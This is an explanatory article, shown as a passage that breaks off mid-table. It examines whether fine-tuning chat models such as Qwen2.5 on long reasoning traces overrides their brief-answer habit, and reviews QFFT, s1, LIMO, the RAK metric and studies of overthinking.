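# Whether fine-tuning on questions paired with long reasoning overrides a model's habit of answering briefly

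## How a model comes to answer briefly, and how it is taught to reason at length

Fine-tuning on long reasoning teaches a chat model to work through problems at length. A stronger model writes out detailed solutions, with the doubts, checks and second attempts left in, and a smaller model trains on questions paired with those solutions. The smaller model usually gets much better at hard mathematics, but it also tends to write at length about problems it used to finish in a few lines. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggested in *QFFT, Question-Free Fine-Tuning for Adaptive Reasoning* (June 2025) that this happens because training on the pairs overrides the model's older habit of answering briefly. Their proposed remedy is to leave the questions out of training. The explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

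### Tokens, templates and the short default

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Researchers also measure response length in tokens. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special end token. The length of a response therefore depends on how soon the end token becomes likely.

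Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents. Developers turn it into a chat model through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. A chat template uses fixed markers to separate the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the user's message and the model's reply. Because the same markers appear in every training example, the marker that opens the reply becomes a cue for the kind of reply that followed it in training.

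A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt leaves the length and style of the answer open. For mathematics, that is typically a worked solution that goes straight to the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024, behaves this way, and so does the 32-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on these two models. Their test prompt does not leave the style entirely open, since it asks for step-by-step reasoning, but it does not ask for many steps or for any checking.

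A direct step-by-step solution without checking or backtracking is short reasoning ("Short CoT" in the papers, for chain of thought). In long reasoning ("Long CoT") the model checks, doubts and revises its own steps. Suppose the question is what 15% of 80 comes to. A response in the short style, invented for illustration, might run:

> 10% of 80 is 8, and 5% is half of that, 4. So 15% of 80 is 8 + 4 = 12.

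And one in the long style:

> Okay, I need 15% of 80. 10% of 80 is 8, and 5% is half of that, so 4. That makes 12. Wait, let me check. 15% is 0.15, and 0.15 × 80 is 12. Good. Hmm, could the question mean 80 reduced by 15%? That would be 68. No, it asks for 15% *of* 80. Let me try fractions as well: 15/100 is 3/20, a twentieth of 80 is 4, and three of those make 12. So the answer is 12.

Everything after the first "12" in the long version is wasted, but on other questions the same kind of checking corrects a wrong answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a fine-tuned model that counts the r's in "raspberry", gets 2 and is about to stop. The researchers block the stop and append "Wait" to its reasoning, after which the model goes through the word again and gets 3. Researchers treat reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" as signs of long reasoning. Despite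 their names, long and short reasoning differ in whether the model checks its work, so a lengthy solution with no checking would still be short reasoning.

### Where the long responses come from

The usual teacher is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a precursor called R1-Zero learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, not from reasoning written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a question many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. R1-Zero was rewarded for a correct final answer and for the right format, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. During training, its average response grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students,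 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The reward did not penalize length, so R1-Zero had no direct incentive to be brief when a question was easy. DeepSeek then built R1 itself with further rounds of training, partly to make the reasoning readable.

Distillation means fine-tuning one model on responses written by another, usually a stronger one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek's version in three steps: R1 writes long solutions to a large set of problems, a filter keeps the correct ones, and smaller Qwen and Llama models train on those. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the distilled Qwen2.5 models trained on about 800,000 samples, and DeepSeek reported that they outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. Other groups soon tried to get the same effect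 with their own data. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the typical dataset as maths or coding problems, each with one or more validated responses from R1. Three such datasets recur in the research on models' habit of answering briefly.

**s1.1** has 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics. They took 384 from sources they trusted. From the rest, they removed every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve, then sampled across subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning. Google's Gemini wrote the original responses. A week after release, the team created s1.1 by having R1 write new ones. Only 63% of the R1 responses reach the right answer, which the team accepted because they wanted the reasoning process. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on the original thousand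 examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 817 examples from tens of millions of maths problems. They dropped the problems that a small Qwen maths model solved within a few attempts, then those that R1 and other strong models solved too often. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this dataset raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%. Liu and colleagues describe the LIMO responses as distilled from R1, but Ye and colleagues say they drew on official solutions, human experts and several models including R1, and then selected for quality. The difference probably matters little here, because they selected for very frequent verification, among other things, whoever had written the solution.

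Bespoke-Stratos has 17,000 examples covering maths, code, science and puzzles. R1 wrote the responses in an hour and a half, and the filter removed wrong answers but did not screen out easy questions. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* announcement reports that fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 74.2% to 82.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, which is three more problems out of 30. Each example also carries a system prompt that asks for a long thinking process before the answer, so the data link long reasoning to an explicit request for it as well as to the question.

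Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues explain the surprisingly large effect of 1,000 examples in much the same way. They suggest that the model already learned to reason from its pretraining data and that fine-tuning only activates this ability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys some support for this, including evidence that models have an internal direction for backtracking before any reasoning training. It also cites work in which fine-tuning and distillation create new components that contribute to reasoning, so fine-tuning may do more than activate an existing ability.

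Both s1.1 and LIMO deliberately filter out easy questions, because hard ones make better training material. As a side effect, their training sets contain no easy questions with short answers for contrast. The examples are therefore as consistent with reasoning at length about everything as with reasoning at length only about hard questions.

### What the training loss rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts, token by token. It does so by lowering a quantity called the loss:

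$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question inside its chat template, $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the tokens of the response, $r_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's weights. $P_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the training response. If that probability is 1, the term is zero. The smaller the probability, the larger the term. (Many implementations divide the sum by the number of tokens, which makes it an average.)

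The question appears only to the right of the bar, so the model takes it as input but isn't trained to predict it. This is called masking the question from the loss, and Muennighoff and colleagues train this way. A masked question, unlike a removed one, still affects every probability in the sum, so the model learns which response goes with which question.

As a toy example, suppose the training response to "What is 15% of 80?" consists of the three tokens "12", "wait" and "12". Before fine-tuning, the model gives the first "12" a probability of 0.80. Because this already answers the question, the model then gives the end token a probability of 0.90 and "wait" only 0.01. After "wait", it gives the second "12" a probability of 0.50.

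| Position | Token in the training response | Probability before training | Contribution to the loss | Upward push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 2 | wait | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token. The gradient pushes up the training token's score by one minus its probability, and pushes down every other token's score by its own probability. The biggest upward push therefore goes to the training token to which the model gave the lowest probability, which here is "wait". That token accounts for 83% of the total loss of 5.52. At the same position, the end token gets a downward push of 0.90. The model had the right answer and was about to stop, and the training step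 makes it less likely to stop there.

The loss has no term for the difficulty of the question, whether the check was needed, or the number of tokens spent, so it doesn't determine whether the change stays confined to hard questions or spreads to easy ones. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, an update made on an olympiad problem can alter its reply to a primary-school one, but only experiments can show by how much.

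An experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues shows that a model can reason for much longer when many of its training examples lack their endings. They trained one model on examples cut off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the ending from 74% of them, and another on the complete examples. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on truncated examples averaged 20,721 thinking tokens per problem and got 30% of the problems right, while the other averaged 6,984 tokens and got 50% right. They think this happened because the first model had seldom trained on the transition from reasoning to final answer, and so rarely gave that transition a high probability.

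### The argument in four premises

Liu and colleagues start from the picture of a mapping. Before fine-tuning, a question leads to a short response. Fine-tuning on pairs installs a new mapping from questions to long responses, and in their hypothesis the new mapping overwrites the old one, so that the model reasons at length whatever the question. They call this Override. As an argument it has four premises:

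1. The starting model answers briefly by default.
2. After SFT on questions paired with long responses, it reasons at length even where brief answers worked.
3. The pairing of question and long response is the cause.
4. Another training target can teach long reasoning and keep the default.

The first premise is the least controversial, although Liu and colleagues' main results give response lengths only for fine-tuned models, not for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ye and colleagues' side-by-side answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and their fine-tuned version fit the premise, but they are only one example. The original model leaves a wrong statement uncorrected, while the fine-tuned model checks that 24 minutes is 0.4 of an hour.

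A high average length after training is not enough to support Premise 2, because the training is meant to produce long answers to hard questions. The relevant cases are questions that the model could already answer briefly. Premise 3 is a causal claim, and there are obvious alternative explanations. The long responses might have the same effect whatever came before them, or the cause might be that the training set contains no short responses.

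Premise 4 can be true even if premise 3 is false. A training method might preserve the model's habit of answering briefly simply because it changes the model less. Its success would then be weak evidence about why the model loses that habit under ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' candidate method is question-free fine-tuning (QFFT), which trains on the long responses without the questions. Other candidates train on a mix of short and long responses, or on responses the model produced itself.

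### Cost, delay and unrequested changes

Unneeded reasoning costs money because every token takes computation. After SFT on s1.1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct spends an average of 1,700 tokens, or close to 1,300 words, on each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Liu and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the tokens in long reasoning on simple questions are redundant. The user also has to wait, because the model produces its tokens one after another. At 50 tokens a second, 1,700 tokens take 34 seconds. Hu and colleagues list overthinking among the failures of reasoning models because redundant reasoning can make the results worse.

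Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 817 maths problems in LIMO, its accuracy on the law questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 53.0% to 5.5%. Most questions in that exam have ten options, so a model that had only forgotten its law should still score around 10% by guessing. The lower score suggests that the fine-tuned model often failed to give an answer that the grading software could read. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and forgetting of general knowledge, but they report this same problem with their fine-tuned 7B models on a different test, where most answers could not be extracted.

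## Whether fine-tuned models reason at length indiscriminately

Premise 2 is that after SFT on questions paired with long responses, a model reasons at length even where a brief answer would have worked. Brief answers do work for some questions. On the simple questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B gets 93.6% right without producing any thinking tokens. Liu and colleagues say fine-tuned models reason at length "indiscriminately", but the meaning of that word is less clear.

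Reasoning at length indiscriminately could mean three things. A model might check and doubt its steps on every question, easy or hard. It might use as many tokens for a grade-school sum as for an olympiad problem. Or it might carry the style into every subject, so that a model trained on mathematics also starts double-checking its answers about law. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, it might end every answer with "Wait, let me check" even though its answers range from 50 tokens to 20,000.

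### A score for matching style to difficulty

To measure style, Liu and colleagues devised the Reasoning Adaptability Kappa (RAK). It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. One "rater" is the starting model. If it answers a question correctly in its usual short style, the question counts as solvable, meaning that a brief answer would have been enough. The other "rater" is the fine-tuned model's choice between short and long reasoning. The two agree when the fine-tuned model reasons briefly on a solvable question, or at length on an unsolvable one. The score is

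$$\text{RAK} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if the model gave the same number of brief answers but scattered them at random. Call the number of solvable questions with short reasoning $a$ and with long reasoning $b$, and the number of unsolvable questions with short reasoning $c$ and with long reasoning $d$. With $N$ questions in all,

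$$p_o = \frac{a+d}{N}, \qquad p_e = \frac{(a+c)(a+b)+(b+d)(c+d)}{N^2}$$

Liu and colleagues multiply the result by 100, so a perfect match scores 100 and no relation at all scores 0.

Suppose the starting model solves 375 of 500 invented questions, which is close to the 74.2% that Bespoke Labs reported for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500. Suppose also that a fine-tuned model reasons briefly on 15 of those 375 questions and on none of the other 125. It agrees with the starting model on 15 + 125 = 140 questions, so $p_o$ is 0.28. Chance agreement is (15 × 375 + 485 × 125) / 500², or 0.265. The score is 0.015 / 0.735, which is about 2 on the scale of 100. The table adds four more invented models.

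| Invented model | Brief on solvable (of 375) | Brief on unsolvable (of 125) | $p_o$ | $p_e$ | RAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always long | 15 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.265 | 2 |
| Selective | 300 | 40 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 44 |
| Always long | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always short | 375 | 125 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Brief on a random 40% | 150 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The always-short model makes the right choice on three quarters of the questions but scores 0, the same as the always-long model, because actual agreement equals chance agreement when the choice never varies. The starting model is more or less the always-short model, so its RAK would be about 0 before any fine-tuning, and a score near 0 afterwards cannot show that something got worse.

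RAK also doesn't measure waste, because its formula contains no token counts. A model that adds "Wait, yes, that's right" to every answer scores 0, and so does one that writes 20,000 tokens about everything. A model that picks its style at random, as in the last row, also scores 0, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the style is uniform.

RAK is especially hard to interpret on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the competition, because nearly all of its 30 questions are too hard for the starting model. If the starting model solves three, a model that always reasons at length makes the right choice on 27 of the 30 questions but scores 0. Answering one of the three solvable questions briefly would raise its score to 47, while answering one unsolvable question briefly instead would lower it to −5. Liu and colleagues average over 16 attempts per question, which reduces some of this sensitivity,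 but a score of 0 on AIME25 is still little reason to fault a model.

The score also depends on how one recognizes long reasoning. Liu and colleagues look for reflective keywords, with "wait" as their standard example, and in one analysis they treat the first "wait" as the point where a response turns from short to long. Other papers use more keywords. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) lists ten words and phrases, including "but" and "not sure". *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) lists 50, including "perhaps", "another" and "mistake".

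A short list of words for detecting long reasoning misses a model that writes "let me verify this another way", while a long list picks up ordinary prose. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, counted such words in answers to ordinary GSM8K questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct almost never wrote "wait", but it wrote "but" about once in every ten answers, so a list that included "but" would count some direct solutions as long reasoning.

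Using the starting model to judge difficulty is sensible, since it provides the best available record of which questions could be solved with short answers by default. But this assumes that fine-tuning barely changed the model's ability to solve problems briefly. A bigger problem is that the judgement uses information the fine-tuned model doesn't have. If the starting model solves 375 questions out of 500, one in four of its short answers is wrong, and the wrong ones can't be identified from the question alone. Checking every answer might then be a reasonable policy, even though it scores 0.

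Long reasoning is much harder to justify on GSM8K. *Gold-Switch* (Lee, Kwon and Hwang, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 94.2%, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 96.2% and took about six times as long.

### Nearly one style, but not one length

After ordinary SFT, Liu and colleagues' models all have RAK scores close to 0. Each cell below gives the average tokens per response, then the RAK score.

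| Model after SFT | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, s1.1 | 1.7K, 1.8 | 5.3K, 3.5 | 17.7K, 0 |
| 7B, LIMO | 1.8K, 0.2 | 5.8K, 6.1 | 17.1K, 0.2 |
| 7B, Bespoke-Stratos | 1.4K, 2.3 | 5.7K, 4.6 | 13.8K, 0.1 |
| 32B, s1.1 | 2.1K, 0.2 | 4.1K, 4.2 | 16.2K, 0 |
| 32B, LIMO | 1.9K, 1.0 | 3.9K, 8.8 | 13.2K, 0 |

The highest score is 8.8. Runs on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, range from 0 to 7.1. For a sense of scale, a score of 3.5 on the invented set of 500 questions would correspond to about 25 brief answers, all of them to solvable questions. (Models that Liu and colleagues trained without the questions score between 38 and 48 on MATH500.)

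Random choice would also produce low scores, but it doesn't fit the word counts. Fan and colleagues found that s1.1-32B, the published model fine-tuned on s1.1, used "wait" an average of six times per answer on ordinary GSM8K questions. Some answers could still have no "wait", but probably not many. So for models fine-tuned on these datasets, the claim of a nearly uniform style looks right.

Bespoke-Stratos gives the same result, even though its makers did not screen out easy questions. This is probably because DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses, and R1 reasons at length about easy questions too. Fan and colleagues counted 3.5 "wait"s per answer when R1 itself did GSM8K. If R1 never answers briefly, including easy questions in the training set doesn't give the fine-tuned model any brief answers to learn from.

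The claim that fine-tuned models reason at length indiscriminately is false if "indiscriminately" means at the same length on every question. The 7B model trained on s1.1 uses about ten times as many tokens on an AIME25 problem as on a GSM8K problem, with MATH500 in between. The benchmarks fall in the same order in all the other rows.

Writing more on harder questions isn't necessarily evidence of good judgement, because harder problems need more steps in any style. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used 246 tokens on GSM8K and 1,114 on a selection of MATH500 questions, with hardly any reflection words. A model can also write more because it keeps going until it reaches an answer.

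Hassid and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's responses, reasoned longer on harder questions. They sorted competition questions into three equal groups by how often the model solved them. It averaged 5,300 thinking tokens on the easiest third, 13,300 on the middle third and 15,700 on the hardest. But within the easiest third, correct attempts averaged 4,900 tokens and incorrect ones 13,700. The questions were no harder for the failed attempts, so difficulty alone doesn't set the length.

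The survey by Hu and colleagues describes studies in which reasoning length rises with a problem's complexity and then falls on the most complex problems, even though the model has tokens left. In other studies, length correlates more strongly with a problem's similarity to the training data than with the amount of computation the problem needs.

GSM8K and AIME also differ in several ways, so a cleaner test would keep the task fixed and vary its size. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On tasks that in theory require more reasoning as they grow, the model's token use rose in proportion to their size. On easy tasks, such as finding a maximum, it didn't use more tokens on larger instances. The same test on the s1.1 and LIMO models would show whether they adjust their reasoning length to a problem's difficulty or only to its size.

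A model that reasons longer on harder problems may still use the wrong number of tokens. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best token budget on MATH500 runs from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest. Those budgets come from a different set-up, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a model that uses 1,700 tokens on a grade-school word problem is reasoning too long on easy problems, even though it correctly uses more tokens on harder ones.

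### Training on shorter long responses

If a fine-tuned model copied the length of its training responses, training it on shorter ones would shorten its reasoning. Hassid and colleagues tested this. They had QwQ-32B answer each of the 1,000 questions in the s1 dataset ten times, then built three training sets: S1-short with the shortest response to each question, S1-long with the longest, and S1-random with one picked at random. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set and tested them on three mathematics competitions.

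| Training set | 32B: thinking tokens | 32B: accuracy | 7B: thinking tokens | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1-short | 16,706 | 57.9% | 23,256 | 18.0% |
| S1-random | 17,729 | 56.3% | 24,686 | 18.2% |
| S1-long | 18,094 | 56.0% | 25,586 | 16.8% |

Training on the shortest responses cut the length by only 5.8% at both model sizes. The training responses probably differed by much more. When Hassid and colleagues sampled QwQ-32B 20 times per question on the same competitions, the shortest response was on average 31% shorter than a random one. So the fine-tuned models seem to learn a way of working through questions rather than copy length directly, and the question then determines much of the length.

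Two features of the experiment could also have kept the differences small. Responses could not exceed 32,768 tokens, and a 7B model that fails more than 80% of the time will often run close to that limit. The benchmarks were all hard (the fourth was GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions), so the results would not show an effect on easy questions, where long reasoning is wasteful. Even the shortest of QwQ's ten responses is long reasoning, so the experiment does not test what happens when the training set includes direct solutions.

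### A fine-tuned model that is brief on easy questions

The best evidence against premise 2 as a general rule comes from the same R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek trained it by SFT on R1's responses, just as Muennighoff and colleagues did with s1.1-32B, and yet the two behave quite differently on easy questions. These are Fan and colleagues' measurements on 582 ordinary GSM8K questions and 58 from MATH500:

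| Model | Tokens, GSM8K | Tokens, MATH500 | "Wait"s per GSM8K answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 1,114 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 3,246 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,200 | 3.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,037 | 6.0 |

(Fan and colleagues give exactly the same two lengths for QwQ-32B as for s1.1-32B, so one of those rows is probably a copying error. Liu and colleagues' own 32B model trained on s1.1 is in the same region, with 2,100 and 4,100 tokens.)

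An average of 0.4 "wait"s means that at least 60% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's answers contain none. On grade-school problems, its answers are shorter than its teacher's. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, measured similar lengths for it, 551 tokens on GSM8K and 3,058 on MATH500. They also used another language model to identify responses that repeatedly verify information that is already correct. It flagged 5.9% of the GSM8K responses and 62% of the MATH500 responses, so R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's style varies with difficulty.

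Oddly, the same judge classed more than 80% of this model's responses on each dataset as overthinking. A label that covers most 551-token answers to word problems is too broad to be very useful here. Those answers may contain some unnecessary reasoning, but they are much shorter than the s1.1 models' 2,000 tokens.

It is unclear why the two models differ. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on about 800,000 samples, while s1.1-32B was trained on 1,000. The larger set may have included many easy questions with fairly short responses, which would have given R1-Distill-Qwen-32B examples of brevity that s1.1-32B lacked.

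The starting models may also differ. Hassid and colleagues describe R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whereas Lee and colleagues pair it with Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained model before instruction tuning. If Lee and colleagues are right, the distilled model had no chat default to preserve, so its brief answers can't come from one. Either way, SFT on a stronger model's long responses does not always produce a uniform style. Premise 2 holds for the small datasets that Liu and colleagues tested, but not for fine-tuning in general.

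### What the extra tokens do on easy questions

Researchers complained about overthinking before QFFT. In December 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked early reasoning models for the sum of 2 and 3. QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental Qwen model, used 901 tokens and solved the problem 13 times. It completed the first solution after 39 tokens. Later solutions used subtraction as a check, binary and Roman numerals, and modular arithmetic. Lee and colleagues report that the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-72B used 7 tokens for the same problem.

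Chen and colleagues then counted the solutions in many responses, where a solution is any stretch of text that explicitly reaches an answer. On MATH500, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions for the two easiest levels and 3.9 for the two hardest, and QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.7 and 3.0. The models solved easy problems more times than hard ones, even though total tokens rose steadily with difficulty. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct.

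These models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the study can't show what SFT does to a chat model. It does show that R1 gives several solutions to easy questions when one would do, so a model fine-tuned on R1's responses to such questions is trained on the extra solutions too.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures surplus reasoning by cutting it short. The researchers divided complete reasoning traces from six open models into steps of about 256 tokens. They cut each trace after every step, had the model answer 16 times from that point, and recorded the share of correct answers. Their overthinking ratio is the share of thinking tokens that come after accuracy first peaks. If a trace of 4,000 tokens first reaches its best accuracy at 1,000, the ratio is 75%.

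Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the ratio is 64.3%. It is 78.8% on MATH500 and 57.2% on AIME, so a larger share of the reasoning is surplus on the easier benchmark. The three DeepSeek distilled models among the six fit this pattern, with 79% to 85% on MATH500 and 59% to 63% on AIME. Two Qwen3 thinking models have higher ratios on MATH500, around 90%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has only 45%. *DyCon* (2026) reports a similar result using a simpler method: the correct answer typically appears in the first third to half of the reasoning.

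R1-Distill-Qwen-32B writes much less on easier problems, but 84.6% of what it writes on MATH500 comes after the point where it could have stopped. Across the six models, accuracy on MATH500 is on average only 1.8 percentage points lower at the end of the trace than at its peak, so the extra text does little harm there. On GPQA-Diamond the gap is 17 points, though some of that is probably noise, because the method picks the highest of many estimates, each based on 16 answers.

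All of these measurements also rely on hindsight. A check that confirms a correct answer looks redundant to someone who knows the answer is correct, but the model would have to recognize this without an answer key. The average ratio differed by 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question, so a question may not need a fixed amount of reasoning.

### Questions with no answer

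Questions that lack necessary information are a harsher test. Fan and colleagues wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and altered 940 word problems and competition questions by removing a condition or attaching the wrong question. The sensible response is to say that something is missing, which takes a sentence or two.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used 219 tokens per answer on the spoiled GSM8K questions, slightly fewer than on the intact ones, and pointed out the problem 44% of the time. s1.1-32B used 5,024 tokens and pointed it out 16% of the time. Between the intact and spoiled questions, its use of "wait" rose from 6 to 22 times per answer, and its use of "alternatively" from 4 to 42. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used 519 tokens on the intact questions and 2,302 on the spoiled ones.

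Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to examine the reasoning step by step. In every response to a GSM8K question with missing information, s1.1-32B raised the possibility that something was missing, on average within the first two steps. It then kept reasoning, rereading the question and guessing what the user might have meant, so failure to notice the gap was not the main problem.

This makes it hard to conclude that the fine-tuned models are responding to difficulty when they write more on AIME than on GSM8K. A spoiled word problem requires no advanced mathematics, yet the models go on for thousands of tokens because they never reach an answer they can confirm. The same mechanism would produce long responses on AIME, where models also take longer to reach an answer.

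To see whether distillation passes on the habit, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of R1's responses, all to the meaningless formulas, and tested it on GSM8K. The fine-tuned model gave much longer answers than the original to both spoiled and intact questions, and it pointed out missing information less often. Its answers also differed in length between the two kinds of question, unlike the original model's.

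A few dozen examples were enough to lengthen responses even to questions that look nothing like the training questions, which is good evidence that long reasoning spreads. It is weaker evidence about missing premises in particular, because Fan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 50 long responses to well-posed questions. R1's responses to these formulas averaged 4,757 tokens and pointed out the problem only 6% of the time, so the smaller model was learning from very long responses that nearly always continued when they should have stopped. Fan and colleagues also did not try leaving the questions out, so the experiment doesn't show whether pairing them with the responses matters.

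### Subjects other than mathematics

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) points out that research on overthinking has mostly covered mathematics and science. The main evidence from outside those fields is the accuracy that Liu and colleagues report on MMLU-Pro and LLM-AggreFact. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam. LLM-AggreFact, which they use to detect hallucination, asks whether a document supports a claim.

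| Model | MMLU-Pro | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.0% | 55.2% |
| 7B, SFT on s1.1 | 43.1% | 25.5% |
| 7B, SFT on LIMO | 29.3% | 8.9% |
| 7B, QFFT on s1.1 | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 7B, QFFT on LIMO | 48.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.2% | 75.3% |
| 32B, SFT on s1.1 | 64.9% | 60.5% |
| 32B, SFT on LIMO | 52.4% | 62.2% |
| 32B, QFFT on s1.1 | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| 32B, QFFT on LIMO | 73.4% | 75.8% |

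After SFT on mathematics problems from LIMO, the 7B model scores much lower on tests in other areas. It loses more than ten points on MMLU-Pro and falls to 8.9% on LLM-AggreFact. Forgetting alone doesn't explain the 8.9%, because LLM-AggreFact has only two possible answers and guessing would get about half of them right.

Liu and colleagues could not extract most of the 7B SFT models' answers on this test, and the scores are consistent with that explanation. If the readable answers were as accurate as the original model's, the software would have read about one answer in six from the model that scored 8.9% and a little under half from the s1.1 version.

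The same thing probably happened on parts of MMLU-Pro. After SFT on LIMO, the 7B model scores below chance in law (5.5%) and psychology (9.3%), and barely above chance in history (12.0%). But it improved from 20.3% to 52.0% in physics, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its overlap with mathematics, and from 24.3% to 54.8% in business. Forgetting may account for part of the losses, but the model seems to have trouble giving a readable answer mainly on questions unlike its training data.

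The baseline scores are similarly odd. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores only 11.8% in chemistry and 15.8% in engineering, but 36.4% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. The model probably knows more chemistry than that, and unreadable or unfinished answers may have lowered its score too. If so, fine-tuning, with or without the questions, raised scores partly by making the answers readable.

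The results are less extreme at 32B, and Liu and colleagues single out only the 7B models for failed extraction. Training on LIMO still lowers the MMLU-Pro score by almost ten points, while training on s1.1 raises it by nearly three, possibly because s1.1 includes questions from other sciences and LIMO is all mathematics. Both SFT models lose 13 points or more on LLM-AggreFact, where scores are high enough that a real loss of ability is plausible.

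The QFFT models do better on both tests at both sizes, and they keep the original model's scores in psychology, health and economics. In law, however, leaving out the questions reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The original 7B model scores 53.0%, the SFT model 5.5%, and the model trained on LIMO without questions 29.5%.

None of this directly tests whether the long style spreads across subjects. Liu and colleagues report accuracy for these exams, but not how many tokens the models used or how often they wrote "wait". Accuracy doesn't show response length, because a model can fail a law question after 20,000 tokens of checking or after two confident sentences with no final answer letter. The nearest measurements are from science questions. In Hassid and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 3,400 thinking tokens on the GPQA-Diamond questions that were easiest for it and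 7,900 on the hardest. Guan and colleagues put its overthinking ratio on that benchmark at 63.6%. Counting the tokens and reflection words in the law and history responses would do much to answer the question, and would take very little work.

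## Whether pairing questions with long responses is the cause

Premise 3 is that fine-tuned models lose their habit of answering briefly because each long response in training follows a question. One way to test this is to keep the responses the same and change what comes before them. Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment, and it is good evidence that the text before the response matters, but it is much less clear that the question is the part that matters.

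### Keeping the question in a few examples

Liu and colleagues took a set of questions paired with long responses and deleted the question from a random share of the examples. They kept every response and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. They then measured how often the model used short reasoning, apparently on MATH500, which they used for the rest of that pilot study.

| Share of examples that keep their question | Short reasoning after training |
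|---|---|
| 0% | over 50% |
| 0.1% | 40.95% |
| 1% | 13.24% |

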